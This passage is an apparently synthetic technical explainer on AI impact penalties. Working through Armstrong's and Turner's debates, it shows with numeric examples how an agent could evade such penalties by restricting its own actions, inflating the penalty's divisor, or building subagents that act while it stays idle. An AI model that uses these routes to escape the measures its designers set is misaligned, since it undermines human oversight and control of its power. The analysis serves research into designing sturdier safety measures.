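Lindner and colleagues regard offsetting as unsolved. They suggest using a causal graph of the task, a diagram of which events cause which. The agent could undo the steps it took to reach its goal, such as opening the door, but must leave in place the effects of reaching the goal, such as the vase being whole. They can describe how this would work for tasks with a definite goal state, but not for tasks that give reward gradually. For power, the graph would have to distinguish capacity the agent gained as a means to its goal, which it should hand back, from capacity that people have come to depend on as a result of the task.

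## Lowering the reference level before acting

If an agent tries to reduce a one-sided penalty by lowering the reference level before it makes its gain, that step alone will increase the penalty. The penalty depends on how far measured power after an action exceeds measured power after doing nothing, so with a lower reference the same action produces a larger measured gain. Suppose doing nothing leaves an agent's power at 10 and some action takes it to 12, for a penalty of 2λ. If the agent first changes itself so that a single idle step would cut its power to 4, the penalty for the same action is 8λ. Even an ordinary working step that leaves its power at 10 now has a penalty of 6λ.

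The trick works if the agent lowers both sides of the comparison. Suppose it limits itself so that its measured power cannot exceed 9, whatever it does next. Its power is then 9 whether it acts or does nothing, so the penalty for acting is zero. Imposing the limit reduces its power, so a one-sided penalty does not apply to that step either. If the penalty has a divisor, the agent can instead leave the comparison alone and make the divisor larger.

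### The robot that stops itself from going south

In 2020, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated self-restriction with a robot on a grid. The robot can move in four directions or stay put, and it earns its reward the first time it stands on a blue button. The penalty uses one auxiliary goal, which pays 1 point the first time the robot stands on a red button. The red button serves only to measure the robot's power. From n squares away, the robot's attainable utility for the red goal is γⁿ, so its measured power rises as it walks towards the red button and falls as it walks away.

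The short route to the blue button takes eight moves. It starts and ends seven squares from the red button and passes within three squares of it, as in a straight corridor running east with the red button three squares south of its midpoint. With γ = 0.99, measured power is 0.932 at seven squares and 0.970 at three. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the approach adds about 0.038λ to the penalty. If the penalty is two-sided, walking away adds the same amount, for a total of about 0.076λ.

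Armstrong then lets the robot block itself from moving south for a set number of turns. This is a free action, meaning it takes no time. If the robot chooses eight turns, the fastest way to the red button is to walk to the square above it, wait until the block ends and then go south three times, which takes eleven turns in total. Measured power drops to 0.895. For this drop, a two-sided penalty is 0.037λ and a one-sided penalty is zero.

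The robot now walks east. It cannot go south until the ninth turn, so moving one square nearer does not get it to the red button any sooner, and the approach incurs no penalty. A two-sided penalty deducts another 0.019λ for the last two moves, when the block has almost run out and walking on puts the red button further away.

The table gives the total undiscounted charge for the trip, in multiples of λ. Armstrong gave formulas, and these figures apply his distances to the corridor described above.

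| Turns blocked | One-sided, stepwise inaction | One-sided, inaction since the start | Two-sided, stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.038 | 0.152 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.114 | 0.048 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.056 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.073 |

Five turns are enough under the stepwise baseline because they leave one spare turn in the fastest trip to the red button. An unblocked robot could be standing above the button in four turns, so a robot whose south move is blocked for five could idle for one turn and still be in position when the block ends. The penalty compares each step of the approach with exactly one idle turn, so no step shows a gain. If the robot waits above the button for the fifth turn, the block expires and it stands three squares away with its full power of 0.970 and has incurred no penalty.

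The same slack can hide gains that matter more. Suppose an agent needs four steps of work to get control of a machine, which could then earn 2 points per step forever for an auxiliary goal. With γ = 0.9, the agent's measured power starts at 20 × 0.9⁴, or about 13.1, and rises to 20 as it works, for a total penalty of 6.9λ. If the agent first bars itself from using the machine for that goal until five steps have passed, its measured power falls to 11.8. It can then do the four steps of work, wait one more step, and end at 20 without any penalty. It loses only one step of time on a goal it does not care about.

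Inaction rollouts force the agent to choose a longer block. If the forecast adds h idle steps to both sides of the comparison, the robot has to block its south move for 5 + h turns, so nine idle steps require a block of 14 turns. In Armstrong's version of the example, the robot blocks itself for more than 30 turns. At γ = 0.99, the two-sided penalty without rollouts would be 0.22λ for a block of 31 turns, nearly three times the penalty for walking past the red button, and 0.93λ for a permanent block. The one-sided penalty is zero for both blocks because it ignores losses of power, so the robot can block itself permanently, which defeats a forecast of any length.

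A baseline of inaction since the start is harder to beat, because the reference stays at 0.932 and the robot has to keep its measured power at or below that figure until it has left the area, which takes eleven turns. Armstrong's map also has a 46-move detour that stays at least seven squares from the red button. Under this baseline and a one-sided penalty, the detour also incurs no penalty, but the delay reduces the reward to 63% of its full value, compared with 92% for the short route. By blocking itself, the robot gets the short route's reward without a penalty.

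### Binding oneself against things one would never do

Armstrong calls impact penalties of this kind time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent's current preferences differ from those of its future self. Others can exploit this disagreement to make the agent lose reward for no benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the human version, in which someone with all the information they need still makes a series of decisions that serve their lasting concerns badly. The classic remedy is to bind oneself in advance. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to want to steer towards the sirens once he heard them.

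The robot's case is odder because it never wants to go south, whereas Odysseus's ropes held him back from something he was going to want. The robot gives up the move only because the penalty depends on what it could do if it pursued the red goal as well as possible.

In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong considers two explanations. The stepwise baseline might be at fault, since it resets every turn. Or the fault might lie in defining power by the agent's best possible policy. He concludes that it is the definition of power, and his argument is short. Write the penalty as a function of four things:

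penalty = f(μ, A, s, s′)

Here μ is the environment, A is the set of actions open to the agent, s is its current state and s′ is the baseline state. If the baseline is the starting state or inaction since the start, nothing the agent does affects s′. Under the stepwise baseline, s′ depends only on the previous state. In all three cases, if f does not use A, the penalty is an ordinary reward that depends on one or two states, which gives the agent no reason to remove actions from its own future. Attainable utility uses A because it is the best result that any sequence of actions in A could achieve. Removing an action can therefore lower the penalty even if the agent would never have taken that action.

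The figures in the table are consistent with this. The baseline affects how long the block has to last, but under each baseline some block removes the one-sided penalty. A penalty based on something other than the agent's best possible policy would not have this particular weakness, though it would no longer measure power in the same sense.

Armstrong notes that the robot can also be described as entering a new state in which pressing "south" has the same effect as doing nothing, rather than as removing "south" from its set of actions. Under this description, the set of actions is unchanged and the agent is perfectly consistent, because it prefers some states to others and moves to the ones it prefers. But it still blocks itself and still walks past the red button without penalty. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, similarly argued in response to the robot example that if the robot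 really can restrict itself, the description of the state should include whether it has done so. The problem is then that the penalty makes the reward depend on whether the agent has restricted itself, which the designers did not mean to reward or punish.

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes the trick in general form. If a penalty depends on an agent's potential future actions, the agent has a reason to restrict those actions, which it can do physically, through programming or by letting some possibilities lapse. Building a second agent is one way to do this, and Armstrong chose it because it allows very fine control over the restriction. A penalty meant to limit the agent's power to do something then limits only whether the agent does it.

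If the designers worry about robots pressing the red button, a robot that cannot press it for the next eight turns is safe for those turns. But auxiliary goals usually stand in for power in general. If an agent makes itself unable to achieve those particular goals while keeping everything its own task needs, its ability to achieve them no longer indicates how much power it has.

Suppose a factory agent has a measured power of 10 for each of thirty auxiliary goals. It installs a lock that, like the machine in Turner's survival example, stops the agent whenever it begins to pursue any of these goals, so its measured power falls to 0 for all thirty. A two-sided penalty averaged over the goals is 10λ, applied once. The one-sided penalty is zero, and the agent can then take over the factory for its own purposes without any measured increase in power. Such a complete lock may be hard to build because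 real goals overlap. An agent that makes parts also serves, to some extent, any auxiliary goal that rewards making parts, so its measured power for that goal stays above zero.

### Restrictions that cost the agent something

Turner's own-goal penalty prevents the easiest version of this trick, because any restriction that lowers the agent's measured power also takes away something the agent could have used.

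Armstrong told Turner that the problem still remains, since an agent that can restrict its own future actions at will can redefine its attainable utility for any goal, including its own. Turner broadly agreed, and counted the agent's incentive to commit itself to permanent inaction as soon as possible among the formula's main remaining problems. A reader suggested that the problem might come from modelling the agent as separate from its environment, which leaves changes to the agent's own workings out of the model. Turner found this plausible. He thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem has no clean solution, but said he had not yet thought hard about it.

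In the discussion of Armstrong's robot, Turner also pointed out that other baselines produce the same kind of self-restriction, and that it can be desirable. An agent might limit its general abilities to become better at one narrow task, and designers who fear general power would prefer that to an agent that becomes better at everything. A delivery robot that removes its own ability to enter private homes so that it can have a faster engine without a penalty makes roughly this trade.

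Whether a restriction is an exploit depends on how long it lasts and what it covers. If the delivery robot's lock is permanent and the faster engine is useful only for deliveries, the penalty has worked as intended. If the lock expires after the robot has installed the engine, the robot ends up with both the faster engine and the ability to enter homes. The stepwise baseline treats both cases alike, because by the time the lock expires, the robot would regain that ability even if it did nothing.

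One reader who commented on Armstrong's diagnosis doubted that free actions exist. The reader argued that if a robot can break its own legs, the model should include that action, and that leaving it out is a modelling mistake on top of any flaw in the penalty. The objection is fair, but the example does not need a free action. Suppose the block takes one turn to set up. The robot then reaches the blue button one turn later, so at γ = 0.99 it loses about 0.009 of the button's reward, but it avoids 0.038λ in penalties. Blocking therefore still benefits the robot whenever λ is more than about a quarter of the button's reward.

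The other objection is about who calculates the penalty. If the agent does it internally, it may be able to tamper with the result directly, without restricting its own actions. If an outside evaluator does it, the evaluator can assume the agent still has all its original actions, and the restriction achieves nothing. The trick therefore works only if the evaluator receives some signal of what the agent can no longer do. But an evaluator that accepts such signals might also accept ones it shouldn't. The reader imagined the agent announcing that it will always follow whichever policy meets its goals at the lowest penalty. An evaluator that believed this would drop every heavily penalized action from its calculation, which would remove most of the penalty.

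An evaluator that ignores all announcements and settings would recover the full 0.038λ in the corridor. It has more trouble with restrictions that change the world. If the robot pushes a boulder into the passage to the red button, an accurate evaluator has to count the robot as unable to get through. An evaluator that ignores the boulder penalizes the robot for power it does not have, and will do the same when a landslide blocks the passage. The designers would need a rule for separating obstacles the agent created to lower its penalty from other obstacles. Armstrong's observation about states and actions suggests that this rule will be hard to write, because "the robot has stopped itself from going south" and "the robot is in a place where it cannot go south" can describe the same situation.

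### Making the divisor larger

The divisor in equation 5, V(s) − Q(s, ∅), is the value the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step, so an agent can reduce the penalty by arranging to act when that loss would be very large.

Suppose a robot with γ = 0.9 has run out of material for one step. If it does nothing, its next state is worth 10, so Q(s, ∅) = 9. It could instead install an upgrade, which is possible only now and would make the next state worth 11. The upgrade has a Q of 9.9 and the divisor is 0.9, so the penalty is λ/0.9, or about 1.11λ. With λ = 20, the penalty is about 22.2 and the upgrade's benefit is only 0.9, so the robot doesn't install it.

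Suppose that in the same step the robot also has an offer that it must take now or lose forever. Taking it would be worth 109 in total, 100 more than doing nothing, so V(s) is now 109 and the divisor is 100. The upgrade still raises the next state's value from 10 to 11, but the penalty is only 0.01λ, about a hundredth of what it was before. With λ = 20 the penalty is 0.2, so the robot installs the upgrade and lets the offer lapse.

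An agent might pass up 100 points to make 0.9 because the penalty for pursuing the 100 points can exceed their value. V(s) is the value of the offer to an agent with no penalty. If the offer gave its 100 points immediately, the robot would take it, since equation 5 does not penalize immediate reward. But suppose the reward arrives only after thirty steps of preparation that earn nothing. Each step would incur a penalty of λ/γ, or 22.2, for a discounted total of about 213, far more than the offer is worth. The penalized robot would then have no use for the offer except to enlarge the divisor.

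The offer has to expire for this to work. If it stayed open, waiting one step would only delay the 109 points, a loss of 10.9. An agent might be able to create the deadline itself, for example by instructing a supplier to withdraw an offer unless it hears back by the next step. Setting the deadline leaves the agent's attainable utility unchanged, because it could still accept in time, so even a two-sided penalty with the stepwise baseline would not penalize it. Nor would that penalty count the loss when the deadline passes, because the offer would also have lapsed had the robot done nothing. The exploit therefore comes from the divisor and does not depend on losses going unpenalized. The previous version of Turner's formula, which still penalized decreases, has the same fault.

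A reader of Turner's proposal suggested that an agent might sacrifice its chance of settling distant galaxies so that taking complete control of the Milky Way would incur only a small penalty. More generally, the reader expected the divisor to encourage agents to concentrate their power into particular time steps, when something enormous is at stake and a smaller but still large gain incurs little penalty.

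Turner replied that the designers could bound the reward, for example between 0 and 1 per step, so that no single opportunity could be unboundedly good. He also said that everything depends on whether there is a gap between the penalties for catastrophic plans and for reasonable ones, and he thought there was. He expected some reasonable plans to earn the agent at least about 20% of the maximum reward it could get. He later conceded that it is unclear what happens when reasonable plans have a very low expected reward, as they might if a catastrophe is coming regardless of what the agent does.

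The divisor can still vary widely even when the reward is bounded, because a single step can determine all of an agent's future reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no state can be worth more than 100. An agent that earns 1 point at every step loses 1 point by idling once, so its divisor is 1. If idling once would lose it all present and future reward, the divisor is 100. The divisor can therefore vary by a factor of 100, or by a factor of 1,000 if γ is 0.999.

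The galaxy example fits within these bounds. Suppose, with γ = 0.99, that taking the distant galaxies leads to a state worth 100, taking the Milky Way to one worth 10, and doing nothing to one worth 0. If the galaxies are out of reach, the divisor is 9.9 and the penalty for taking the Milky Way is 1.01λ. If the agent could have had the galaxies but declines them, the divisor is 99 and the penalty is 0.10λ. Declining the galaxies can therefore use up the entire tenfold margin that Turner wanted between catastrophic and acceptable plans. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the exchange.

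### Other divisors

In the same discussion, Turner said that all his changes to the formula except the divisor followed from the idea of penalizing power. He had arrived at the divisor by looking for a scale that makes sense in many situations and that an agent could not exploit to shrink the penalty at will. The reader was not satisfied and wanted explicit conditions that would rule out the alternatives.

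The earlier divisor, Q(s, ∅), is immune to expiring offers, because an offer that lapses during an idle step adds nothing to the value of idling. It also discourages the agent from losing power first. If doing nothing is worth 10, the penalty for a gain of 1 is 0.1λ, but if the agent has let that value fall to 2, the penalty is 0.5λ. Turner dropped this divisor because the penalty for a given gain shrinks as the agent grows stronger. The shrinking penalty also rewards growing in small steps. An agent that doubles its power from 10 to 20 in one step incurs a penalty of 1λ, but in ten steps of 1 the total is about 0.72λ. In very small steps, the total penalty for multiplying its power by a thousand is only about 6.9λ, which is λ times the natural logarithm of 1,000.

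This divisor also depends on where the reward scale sets zero, which is arbitrary. In the upgrade example, adding 1 point to the reward for every step, whatever the agent does, raises the value of doing nothing from 9 to 19. The penalty falls from 0.11λ to 0.05λ, although the agent's choices are the same. Turner acknowledged the problem when a reader raised it, and noted that it disappears if the divisor is the difference between the values of two actions. He suggested comparing some mild action with doing nothing.

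A mild action is a good unit for scaling the penalty only while it stays mild. Suppose the designers choose "make one paperclip", and the agent then connects the paperclip button to a machine that would seize the whole factory. If the agent could already have started that machine some other way, connecting the button does not raise its attainable utility, so the change incurs no penalty. But the penalty for every other gain is now divided by the value of seizing the factory, which makes it small.

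Designers can avoid this by dividing by a constant. A later version of the auxiliary-goal penalty divides only by the number of auxiliary goals, which the agent cannot influence. Nayebi likewise separates the five components of an agent's utility with fixed weight gaps and bounds the task reward, so the trade-off between reward and impact does not change with the agent's circumstances.

The table below compares the penalties for the upgrade, in multiples of λ. Every row uses the gain of 1 in the value of the next state. In the last row, designers keep Turner's divisor but cap it at its ordinary level, which is an additional possibility that follows from the example.

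| Divisor | Upgrade with no offer | Upgrade with the expiring offer | How the agent could still lower the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of doing nothing | 0.11 | 0.11 | Grow in small steps |
| Loss from doing nothing (equation 5) | 1.11 | 0.01 | Act when an offer is about to expire |
| Mild action worth 0.5 more than doing nothing | 2 | 2 | Make the mild action more powerful |
| Constant of 1 | 1 | 1 | Not through the divisor |
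| Loss from doing nothing, capped at 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 | Not by raising the divisor above 0.9 |

A constant divisor lacks the property Turner wanted his divisor to have. Suppose a shutdown is five minutes away and the agent can prevent it. Acting now is barely better than acting one step later, so the penalty under a constant divisor is close to zero. In equation 5, the divisor is also close to zero, so the penalty is about λ. The cap keeps this property because it limits the divisor only from above.

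But capping the divisor raises the penalty for acting in an emergency. If a fire will destroy the factory unless the robot puts it out in this step, doing nothing leads to a state worth 0 and fighting the fire leads to one worth 10. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, equation 5 sets the divisor at 9, so the penalty for fighting the fire is 1.11λ. Capping the divisor at 0.9 raises the penalty to 11.1λ, and a robot with a high λ would let the factory burn.

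## Handing power to another system

Attainable utility describes what one particular agent could do and leaves out what any other machine could do, including one that the agent has built. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical, a term linguists use for words like "I", which refer to different people depending on who speaks. If a robot builds a fleet of trucks and keeps control of them, its measured power rises, but if it gives up control and sends the trucks off to pursue the robot's goal, its measured power may not change at all.

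A subagent is a machine that an agent builds or starts in this way. In *Subagents and impact measures*, a 2020 sequence of posts, Armstrong worked out which penalties an agent can escape by building one. Like the robot that blocks its own southward moves, the agent benefits from limiting its own future actions, but here a second machine keeps working after the agent has stopped.

### Building a subagent without a penalty

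Armstrong's example again has a robot on a grid, with a blue button for its task and a red button for the auxiliary goal, but now each button gives a reward the first time any robot stands on it. The red button is eight moves away, so with γ = 0.99 the robot's measured power is 0.99⁸, or 0.923. The robot can assemble three parts lying beside it into a second robot with the same abilities.

The robot joins the subagent's parts but leaves off the legs. It then installs a program that makes the subagent do nothing for two turns and afterwards follow whatever policy the robot chose. It then attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. At each step, the robot's best way to reach the red button is still to walk there itself, and the two idle turns keep the subagent from interfering. Measured power stays at 0.923 throughout, so under the stepwise inaction baseline the robot incurs no penalty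 for building the subagent.

From then on the robot does nothing, so its actual state always matches the baseline state. The penalty is zero at every later step, whatever the subagent does.

The two idle turns suit this small map, but Armstrong gives a more general program for other environments. On its first turn, the subagent checks whether the agent has begun to pursue the auxiliary goal. If so, the subagent dismantles itself, which returns the agent to where it would have been without the subagent. If not, the subagent works on the main task.

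To see why this works, suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent alone could earn 10 for the auxiliary goal, and that the subagent's work on the main task would happen to earn 4 for it. With the subagent in place, the agent can still pursue the auxiliary goal and get 10, or stand aside and get 4. Attainable utility is the higher of the two, so it stays at 10. If the subagent's work happened to earn 30 instead, the agent would do best on the auxiliary goal by standing aside. Its measured power would rise to 30, and the penalty for switching the subagent on would be 20λ. The subagent can therefore be as capable as the agent likes without adding to the penalty, provided that its actual work does not serve any auxiliary goal better than the agent could alone.

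Armstrong points out that the agent can give the subagent the same goal it has, reward minus penalty. The penalty still refers to the first agent's power, so the subagent can gain power without limit, and it can strengthen or weaken the first agent as needed to keep the penalty low.

In *Appendix*, Armstrong describes a world that makes the danger easier to see. A robot must travel down a very long corridor to reach its blue button. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. Only a teleporting robot can get to the red button, so measured power depends on the distance to the nearest glowing square. With a large enough λ, the penalty works as intended, and the robot zigzags down the corridor, staying at least two moves from every glowing square. But if it has the parts for a subagent,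 it builds one and stays put while the subagent walks to a glowing square and teleports to the blue button. The robot does better this way whenever walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building the subagent.

A reader asked how the first robot benefits if it never reaches the button. In the example, the first robot gets its reward when any robot reaches the button. Armstrong replied that if the reward required the first robot itself to be at the button, the subagent could disable the first robot and carry it there.

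### Forecasts and how to signal past them

Inaction rollouts make the trick harder because the forecast includes any auxiliary reward that the subagent would collect while the agent does nothing. The agent also does nothing in reality, so the subagent cannot behave well in the forecast and differently in the world. In effect, rollouts replace the stepwise baseline with a baseline of inaction from the moment the agent created the subagent.

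*(In)action rollouts*, another of Armstrong's posts, suggests a way round this. The forecast uses the real no-op, but the agent may have another action with only a tiny effect and a tiny penalty. If the agent takes that action instead, the subagent's program can treat it as a signal that the forecast does not apply, and the subagent is then almost unrestricted. Forecasts that use some fixed policy other than inaction are easier to defeat, because the agent can give the signal just by doing nothing.

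A reader doubted that this removes the penalty, since the agent should still be penalized for creating a subagent that actually achieves an auxiliary goal. Armstrong answered that the penalty depends almost entirely on what would happen under policies the agent will never follow, and that the subagent has to behave well only in those cases. The scheme requires that the agent have a suitable near-no-op and that the subagent react to it quickly. Armstrong argued that such programs exist but did not demonstrate this with a trained system.

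### What a fixed reference level still forbids

With a baseline of inaction since the start, doing nothing no longer sets the penalty to zero. In the grid example, the reference level stays at 0.923, so a one-sided penalty applies whenever the robot could reach the red button in fewer than eight moves. The short route to the blue button passes right above the red one, where the robot's measured power would be 0.99. If the penalty is heavy, the robot takes a winding corridor of 28 moves, and the delay reduces its reward to 0.99²⁸, or 0.755.

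A subagent can take the short route in nine moves. When it passes above the red button, it could reach the button in one move, but the first robot is eight moves away, so its measured power is still 0.923. If construction takes three turns, the reward is 0.99¹², or 0.886, and there is no penalty. Building the subagent is worthwhile as long as construction takes fewer than 19 turns.

This requires the first robot to give up control. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south!", shouting would be the robot's quickest way to the red button, and its measured power would be 0.99 after all. For the same reason, Armstrong advises programming the subagent as early as possible and making the program hard to change. A nearly finished machine that the robot could still reprogram would count as part of the robot's power.

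This baseline still places some limits on the subagent. Suppose the red button lies in the short corridor, so that any robot on that route has to cross it. As the subagent approaches, the first robot could obtain the auxiliary reward just by waiting, so its measured power climbs towards 1 and the penalty applies. With a large λ, the subagent can go right up to the button but must not press it, so it has to take the long way round.

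Armstrong shows how weak this restriction is by changing the auxiliary goal so that it rewards a robot only for staying on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can now cross the button by pausing there for one extra turn. The first robot would be penalized for doing the same, because its attainable utility is calculated as if it would pursue the auxiliary goal as well as possible, which would mean leaving after an odd number of turns.

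The agent must not be able to achieve the auxiliary goals, but the agent and subagent together only have to avoid achieving them. Armstrong compares the second restriction to an older proposal, the twenty billion questions. As Naiff and Goel describe it, designers pick billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of a stock exchange, and require the AI to leave them close to their predicted values. The designers choose these features so that any significant expansion would disturb some of them. Auxiliary goals picked to measure power need not have this property, so a subagent might become very powerful before it noticeably affects any of them.

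### Why one half of the penalty holds

Armstrong's general result covers any set of auxiliary goals and depends on the penalty's function f. For a single goal, let v(π, ρ) be the value achieved when the agent follows policy π and the subagent follows policy ρ. The subagent's program responds to whatever the agent does, so write its response to π as σ(π). The reference level is V₀. The agent's excess power, and the excess power of the pair working together, are

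P(agent) = max over π of v(π, σ(π)) − V₀

P(pair) = max over π and ρ of v(π, ρ) − V₀

The pair can choose any combination of policies, including the ones in the first line, so P(pair) is always at least as large as P(agent).

A decrease-only penalty uses a function f that falls, or stays level, as power rises. In that case

f(P(pair)) ≤ f(P(agent))

so if the agent avoids a penalty for weakness, the pair is not too weak either. A one-sided penalty uses a function that rises with power, and the inequality reverses:

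f(P(pair)) ≥ f(P(agent))

The agent's penalty can then be zero while the pair's excess power is enormous. What remains is a limit on actual behaviour. Whatever policy π the agent really follows, it can't do better for the auxiliary goal than its best policy would, so

v(π, σ(π)) − V₀ ≤ P(agent)

If the agent keeps P(agent) at or below zero, the two machines together will not earn more than the reference level for that goal, but they may still have the ability to do so.

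These examples use a reference level of 10 and λ = 1. The "pair" columns give the penalty that designers would want if they could measure the joint power of both machines.

| Agent's power | Pair's power | One-sided, agent | One-sided, pair | Decrease-only, agent | Decrease-only, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 50 | 2 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
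| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The decrease-only penalty on the agent is always at least as large as the penalty designers would want for the pair. The one-sided penalty can miss almost everything.

In another version of the grid, Armstrong tests the limit on weakness. The red button is 15 moves away and the subagent has no legs, so the robot has to give up its own. Without legs, the robot can no longer reach the red button, and its measured power falls from 0.86 to 0. An independent subagent cannot repair this, because the loss remains if it stays off the red button, and pressing the button uses up the one-time reward, which leaves measured power at zero from then on. A subagent that obeys orders solves the problem, because the legless robot could still send it to the red button. The robot can then order it to the blue button without a penalty.

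In a two-sided penalty, the part that penalises gains therefore favours subagents that the agent cannot control, while the part that penalises losses favours subagents that it can. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) supports a similar expectation about losses with a different argument. If resources are limited and the environment is uncertain, penalties that preserve an agent's flexibility should lead it to build only subagents that it can easily stop or give new targets.

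*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* summarises which penalties an agent can neutralise by building a subagent:

| What the penalty covers | Stepwise inaction | Inaction since the start |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the world, not any agent's power | Yes | No |
| Losses of the agent's power | Yes | No |
| Gains in the agent's power | Yes | Mostly |

The first column is "yes" in every row because an agent that has built its subagent can then stay idle forever. In the second column, the penalty on losses still works, but the penalty on gains mostly fails. Armstrong said the opposite would have been better for keeping impact low, and told Turner he had not expected a restriction on losing power to work at all. Three days after Armstrong's summary, Turner published equation 5, which keeps the penalty on gains and drops the one on losses.

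The remaining penalty on losses of power would not be enough if nothing limited gains. Naiff and Goel note that a sufficiently powerful agent can do a great deal of damage and still keep its own options open.

### From an exact balance to an upper limit

A two-sided penalty makes the subagent's job harder because the agent's measured power must neither rise nor fall. Armstrong argues that if a capable subagent can hinder the agent enough to push measured power below the reference level, and help it enough to push measured power above, it can also choose an amount of help in between that matches that level exactly. He compares this to a person who must carry little cash but must not become poor, and who can spend the cash and keep a bank card.

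The balance has to hold for every auxiliary goal at once. Armstrong concedes that this puts many constraints on the two machines, and that construction may use up resources that the subagent then has to compensate for. But a clever agent has many actions to choose from, and since almost any useful action incurs some penalty, the subagent only has to reduce the total penalty, not eliminate it.

A one-sided penalty replaces all these balances with upper limits, and the agent can stay within all of them by becoming helpless. In the teleporter world, the subagent can take the first robot apart with the robot's cooperation. With γ = 0.9, a robot two moves from a glowing square needs three turns to reach the red button, so its measured power is 0.9³, or 0.729. The penalty for arranging its own destruction is up to 0.729λ under the two-sided version and zero under the one-sided version.

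To avoid the two-sided penalty, the subagent has to promise, before it dismantles the robot, that it will teleport the robot to the red button within two turns if the robot ever asks. The robot never asks, but because it could, its measured power stays at 0.729. With thirty auxiliary goals, the subagent would need thirty such promises, each with the right delay, while under the one-sided penalty it needs none.

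Armstrong calls the extreme case the ultimate subagent. The first agent sits in a box inside a second agent, which has committed to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. The second agent is then the first agent with fewer restrictions. Under a one-sided penalty, the commitment is unnecessary, and it doesn't matter whether the agent in the box still works.

One reader of *Appendix* thought that a two-sided penalty would restrain the subagent more than Armstrong expected, because building a machine that will weaken the agent should itself incur a large penalty unless the agent can reverse the damage. Armstrong uses the promises to avoid that penalty. They aren't needed for this purpose when the penalty punishes only increases in power, because the agent can then be weakened without incurring a penalty.

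### Testing the own-goal penalty

Turner's own-goal penalty, which measures the agent's power to achieve its own goal R, makes subagents harder to hide. Under a penalty that uses auxiliary goals, a subagent adds little to measured power if its work does little for those goals. But a subagent is worth building only if it serves R well, so switching it on would raise the agent's measured power under the own-goal penalty, because the agent could then obtain a lot of R-reward by standing aside.

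Turner also argued that the agent has no motive to build a subagent to neutralise the penalty. Such a subagent would have to keep the agent's attainable utility for R the same whatever the agent did. This would prevent the agent from becoming better at achieving R, which was its reason for avoiding the penalty in the first place. He accepted that the agent might build a subagent to smooth out small fluctuations that would otherwise incur penalties, but he saw no reason why an all-powerful subagent would be the most efficient way to do so.

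A reader replied that this argument overlooks which system earns the reward. The values in the formula are those of the agent's actions. The subagent needs to cripple the agent so that all its actions have the same result. It can then maximise R itself, producing plenty of R-reward regardless of what the agent chooses.

That avoids penalties after the subagent exists, but the agent must also avoid them while building it. A reader with the forum name Ofer found a loophole that allows this, and Armstrong then spelled it out. Suppose the agent needs N turns to build the subagent. It first programs the subagent to behave differently depending on when it is finished. If the subagent is ready after N turns, it restrains the agent for one turn and then maximises R. If it is ready after N + 1 turns, it maximises R immediately. Since maximising R begins on the same turn in both cases, pausing construction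 for one turn at any point does not delay it, and continuing to build does not count as a gain over doing nothing.

This example applies Armstrong's construction to equation 5, with numbers that are not his. In three steps, a robot can build a machine that earns 20 points per step for R. With γ = 0.9, the machine is worth 200 points once it starts. Each building step also earns 0.1 points, and the robot has no other source of reward. The table compares an ordinary program, which starts the machine as soon as it is ready, with the program that depends on the date.

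| Building step | Next state after a pause | After building, ordinary program | Penalty | After building, dated program | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146.07 | 162.19 | 1.10λ | 145.99 | 0 |
| 2 | 162.19 | 180.10 | 1.10λ | 162.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 180.10 | 200.00 | 1.10λ | 180.00 | 0 |

With the ordinary program, the three steps incur a penalty of 3.3λ. With the dated program they incur no penalty, because each step leads to a state worth slightly less than the state after a pause. On the fourth step the machine holds the robot still, and from the fifth it earns 20 points per step for ever while the robot does nothing. By starting one step later, the robot loses about 14.6 of the 146 points available, so the trick is worthwhile once λ is above roughly 4.9.

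Without the 0.1 points, building would be exactly as good as pausing, so the divisor in equation 5 would be zero, and Turner's rule for that case would make the robot do nothing. Armstrong's version assumes that building the subagent is close to the best plan for R, which allows a small difference like this.

The example also benefits from the lack of a penalty on decreases. If Turner had kept that penalty, the small shortfalls in the table, divided by very small numbers, would add up to nearly 18λ. The robot could avoid this by adjusting the program until the two values matched exactly. Under the one-sided penalty, a rough program is good enough, as long as any mismatch is a shortfall.

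Armstrong's construction depends on the stepwise baseline. Measured power rises from 146 to 200 as the work proceeds, and comparing it with a baseline of inaction since the start would reveal the increase.

Turner listed the problem as unsolved when he published the formula. He said he would be surprised if this flaw were fatal, because people had often declared his penalties doomed over flaws that turned out to be fixable design choices. He thought that its persistence through all his other improvements was some evidence, but not strong evidence, that it was harder to fix than the earlier ones. Armstrong replied that people had also expected many proposed impact measures to work until he found a way to break them.

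### A random action as the baseline

The subagent tricks all rely on the no-op being a special action. The agent can build a subagent that treats the agent's inaction as an instruction to carry on, and the stepwise penalty is then zero for as long as the agent does nothing. Turner thought that even a random action could serve as the reference, so a reader suggested using one to block subagents. The agent could then no longer make every later comparison equal by doing nothing. It would have to accept a large penalty or give its subagent random orders.

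Turner was wary of the idea because an agent that can predict the random action might steer towards states where that action is nearly the best one, and so gain a lot of power while appearing to gain little. He added that designers could instead compare the agent's choice with the average value over all its available actions, so that there would be no random action to predict.

The reader then withdrew the proposal, because the agent can decide what its actions mean to the subagent. Suppose measured power is 10 if the subagent carries on and 5 if it receives any other order. If only one of ten actions means "carry on", the average is 5.5 and the penalty is 4.5λ at every step. If nine of the ten mean "carry on", the average is 9.5 and the penalty falls to 0.5λ. With 99 actions out of 100, it is 0.05λ. An agent with many available actions can therefore bring the penalty close to zero by having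 the subagent ignore nearly all of them.

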